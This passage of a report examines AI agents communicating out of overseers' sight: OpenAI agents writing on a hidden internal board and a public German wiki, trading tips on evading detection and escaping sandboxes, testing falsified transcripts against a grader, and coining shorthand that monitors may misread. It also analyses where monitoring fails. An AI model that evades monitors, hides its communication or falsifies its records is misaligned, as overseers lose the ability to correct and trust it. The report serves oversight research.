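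This is plausible, given how openly the agents reasoned, but nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed it. Wijk and colleagues did not assess how effective the safeguards were, though they thought the missing filters would probably have blocked many of the actions. OpenAI had also used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitors before running them on old transcripts, and it gives no false-alarm rate. An alert would also have needed a better response than the one in June. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

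### The German wiki

The second incident took place in public, and outsiders discovered it. After the Hugging Face attack, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen searched the internet for other traces of AI agents. Willison (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that they asked the AI model Kimi K3 which kinds of website such agents might be able to write on, then searched the most likely ones. In late August they found DseWiki, a nearly inactive German wiki for programmers.

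Around 18,000 posts were reconstructed, according to TechSpot. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* reports that the posts covered about six weeks and carried 3,700 different names that agents had given themselves. The agents seem to have been working on timed research tasks, and they left one another answers. About half the names suggested a link to OpenAI, and server logs showed that much of the activity came from a Microsoft cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses. OpenAI confirmed the incident after Reuters reported it on 4 September.

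This case comes closer to displacement. When the moderator of the public wiki began deleting pages, agents noticed and made backup copies elsewhere on the site, but the moderator could read these as easily as the originals. The agents also exchanged advice on avoiding detection, according to Seetharaman and Satter in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. The researchers had the posts but not the agents' private reasoning, so nobody outside OpenAI can check how much the wish to hide influenced what the agents did.

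The dates from OpenAI's and Willison's accounts also make it possible to ask whether agents moved between the two channels.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's internal service | German wiki |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | First message | |
| 24 May | | Agents start posting links |
| 2 June | | Moderator removes posts |
| 16–22 June | | About 13,000 edits, then none |
| 27 June | Alert; staff let the test continue | |
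| 1–2 July | | Last burst of edits |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI rebuilds the service, erasing the board | |
| 8 July | New board | |

The wiki was already quiet when OpenAI erased the internal board, so agents didn't move there because of the erasure. The internal board existed before the moderator's first clean-up, so it wasn't a response to that either. OpenAI says the two incidents were unrelated. Separate groups of agents with difficult tasks seem to have each found somewhere to write.

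The agents may have found many such places. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites, though much of it was unconfirmed and OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. Byrd told Fortune (2026) that the agents had "tried a variety of venues" and were active before and after the period the original report covered. An overseer who had closed one of these sites would have had little reason to think the agents were not using others.

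The wiki's moderator could delete pages but couldn't stop the agents, and the posting continued. The largest burst began two weeks after the first clean-up. Activity fell to zero on 22 June, and Willison presumes that OpenAI had shut the agents down.

### Who had to be told

Seetharaman and Satter, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks, and that others inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident. It said the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and so didn't belong in that report.

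OpenAI also argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such incidents, and promised its own framework. Nolan reports that no American law required disclosure. The EU's AI Act gives providers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a serious incident, or two days in the worst cases. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when. Without that date, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met any deadline that applied.

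The dispute matters for oversight because the owners of the places where agents meet may not understand what they are seeing. DseWiki's moderator saw the work of OpenAI's agents as spam and depended on OpenAI for an explanation, because OpenAI could have recognised it.

### Text in plain view that people can't follow

Agents can also become hard to oversee while staying on the channels that monitors watch. Emergence, an AI company, runs simulated societies of agents. In its first season, five worlds of ten agents each ran for just over two weeks (Desmarais, 2026). In the second season, published in September, the agents developed a shared shorthand within days without being told to invent a language.

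*AI Agents Are Talking in Secret Codes Humans Can't Understand* (Tech Times UK, 2026) gives three examples of phrases that agents used. Agents running DeepSeek's model used "forge-smith" for a bot that makes tools for other bots. An Anthropic model described "a paper that ate three cold hands", which apparently meant a document that three independent reviewers had checked. Mistral's agents used "the ledger remembers" more than 5,000 times to warn one another that past behaviour would count against them.

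Emergence could count those 5,000 uses because it had the text, and people worked out what several of the phrases meant from their context, so "secret codes" is the wrong description. Shorthand also doesn't imply that agents are hiding anything. Quadir describes a study by City St George's, University of London, and the IT University of Copenhagen in which groups of language models developed shared conventions just by interacting, as human professions do. But a monitor may misread or miss a harmful message if the words have changed meaning since developers tested the monitor.

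The messages in the Hugging Face incident were in a place nobody was watching, and many were hard to follow. Other agents often seemed to understand a terse message at once, and Wijk and colleagues suggest that this is because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. But once investigators had the material, they decoded 4,489 (77 percent) of the 5,855 files that agents had posted in pieces. Most of the others were damaged or incomplete.

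The volume of text was another obstacle. The investigation used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. Understanding an agent's slang, finding its messages and reading millions of words each require different tools, even though all the text is readable in principle. Agents that exchange activations pose a different problem, because there are no words to find.

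### Does closing readable channels lead to unreadable ones?

If agents kept losing their message boards, they might turn to encryption or hidden codes, and some have at least proposed this. Fortune (2026) reported in February that some agents on Moltbook, a social network where only AI agents may post, appeared to want encrypted channels away from humans. *Emergent Languages in Populations of Language Model Agents* (Beltoft, Brach and colleagues, 2026) identified 518 Moltbook posts about new languages, including 166 about saving tokens (the pieces of words that models process) and 59 about avoiding oversight. Beltoft and colleagues are unsure how far the agents came up with these ideas themselves, since people may have prompted them. Other models could learn all the languages from their descriptions alone, so a monitor that had seen the description could probably read the messages too.

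The Hugging Face incident provides some evidence against a move towards secrecy. The July board was as readable as the one OpenAI had erased, even though its users could use cryptography. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents published keys and sent 429 signed messages, but the signatures only established who had written each message and left the text readable. However, at least one agent encrypted stolen data before storing it in public.

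Agents that don't think anyone is reading their messages have no reason to encrypt them. The agents' attitude to their own transcripts is more informative, because they wrongly believed that an automated grader would check these for cheating. At least a fifth of the agents showed interest in falsifying their transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found small tests of this in about 7 percent of transcripts, but OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed reached the logs its graders and monitors see. The agents showed no interest in disguising their chain of thought, apparently because they didn't expect the grader to read it.

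The agents tried to mislead whoever they believed was reading, and wrote freely where they expected no reader. This is the closest these cases come to showing how agents respond to being watched, and it is not reassuring. If future agents expect monitors to read their reasoning, they may write it less openly. They could learn to expect this from published reports like these.

Closing a message board can't by itself lead agents to exchange activations, because a developer would first have to give them that ability.

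A more promising approach may be to give agents a convenient channel that people can watch. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, discusses a DeepMind paper that suggests a shared communication system to make a swarm of mathematical agents easier to observe. Agents with such a system might not need to improvise their own channels, but OpenAI's agents apparently learned to improvise from training with an official tool, so a better tool could also make them improvise more. An overseer would still have to limit the other places where one agent can write and another can read, and check the agents' actions for signs of places it missed.

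To test displacement directly, researchers could give similar groups of agents the same difficult tasks and an official channel, tell only some groups that people monitor it, and count the messages sent elsewhere. They would have to compare whole groups, so 20 groups of 50 agents would count as 20 observations, because one agent's discovery of another channel spreads quickly. On the July board, 53 agents had posted within three hours of the first message.
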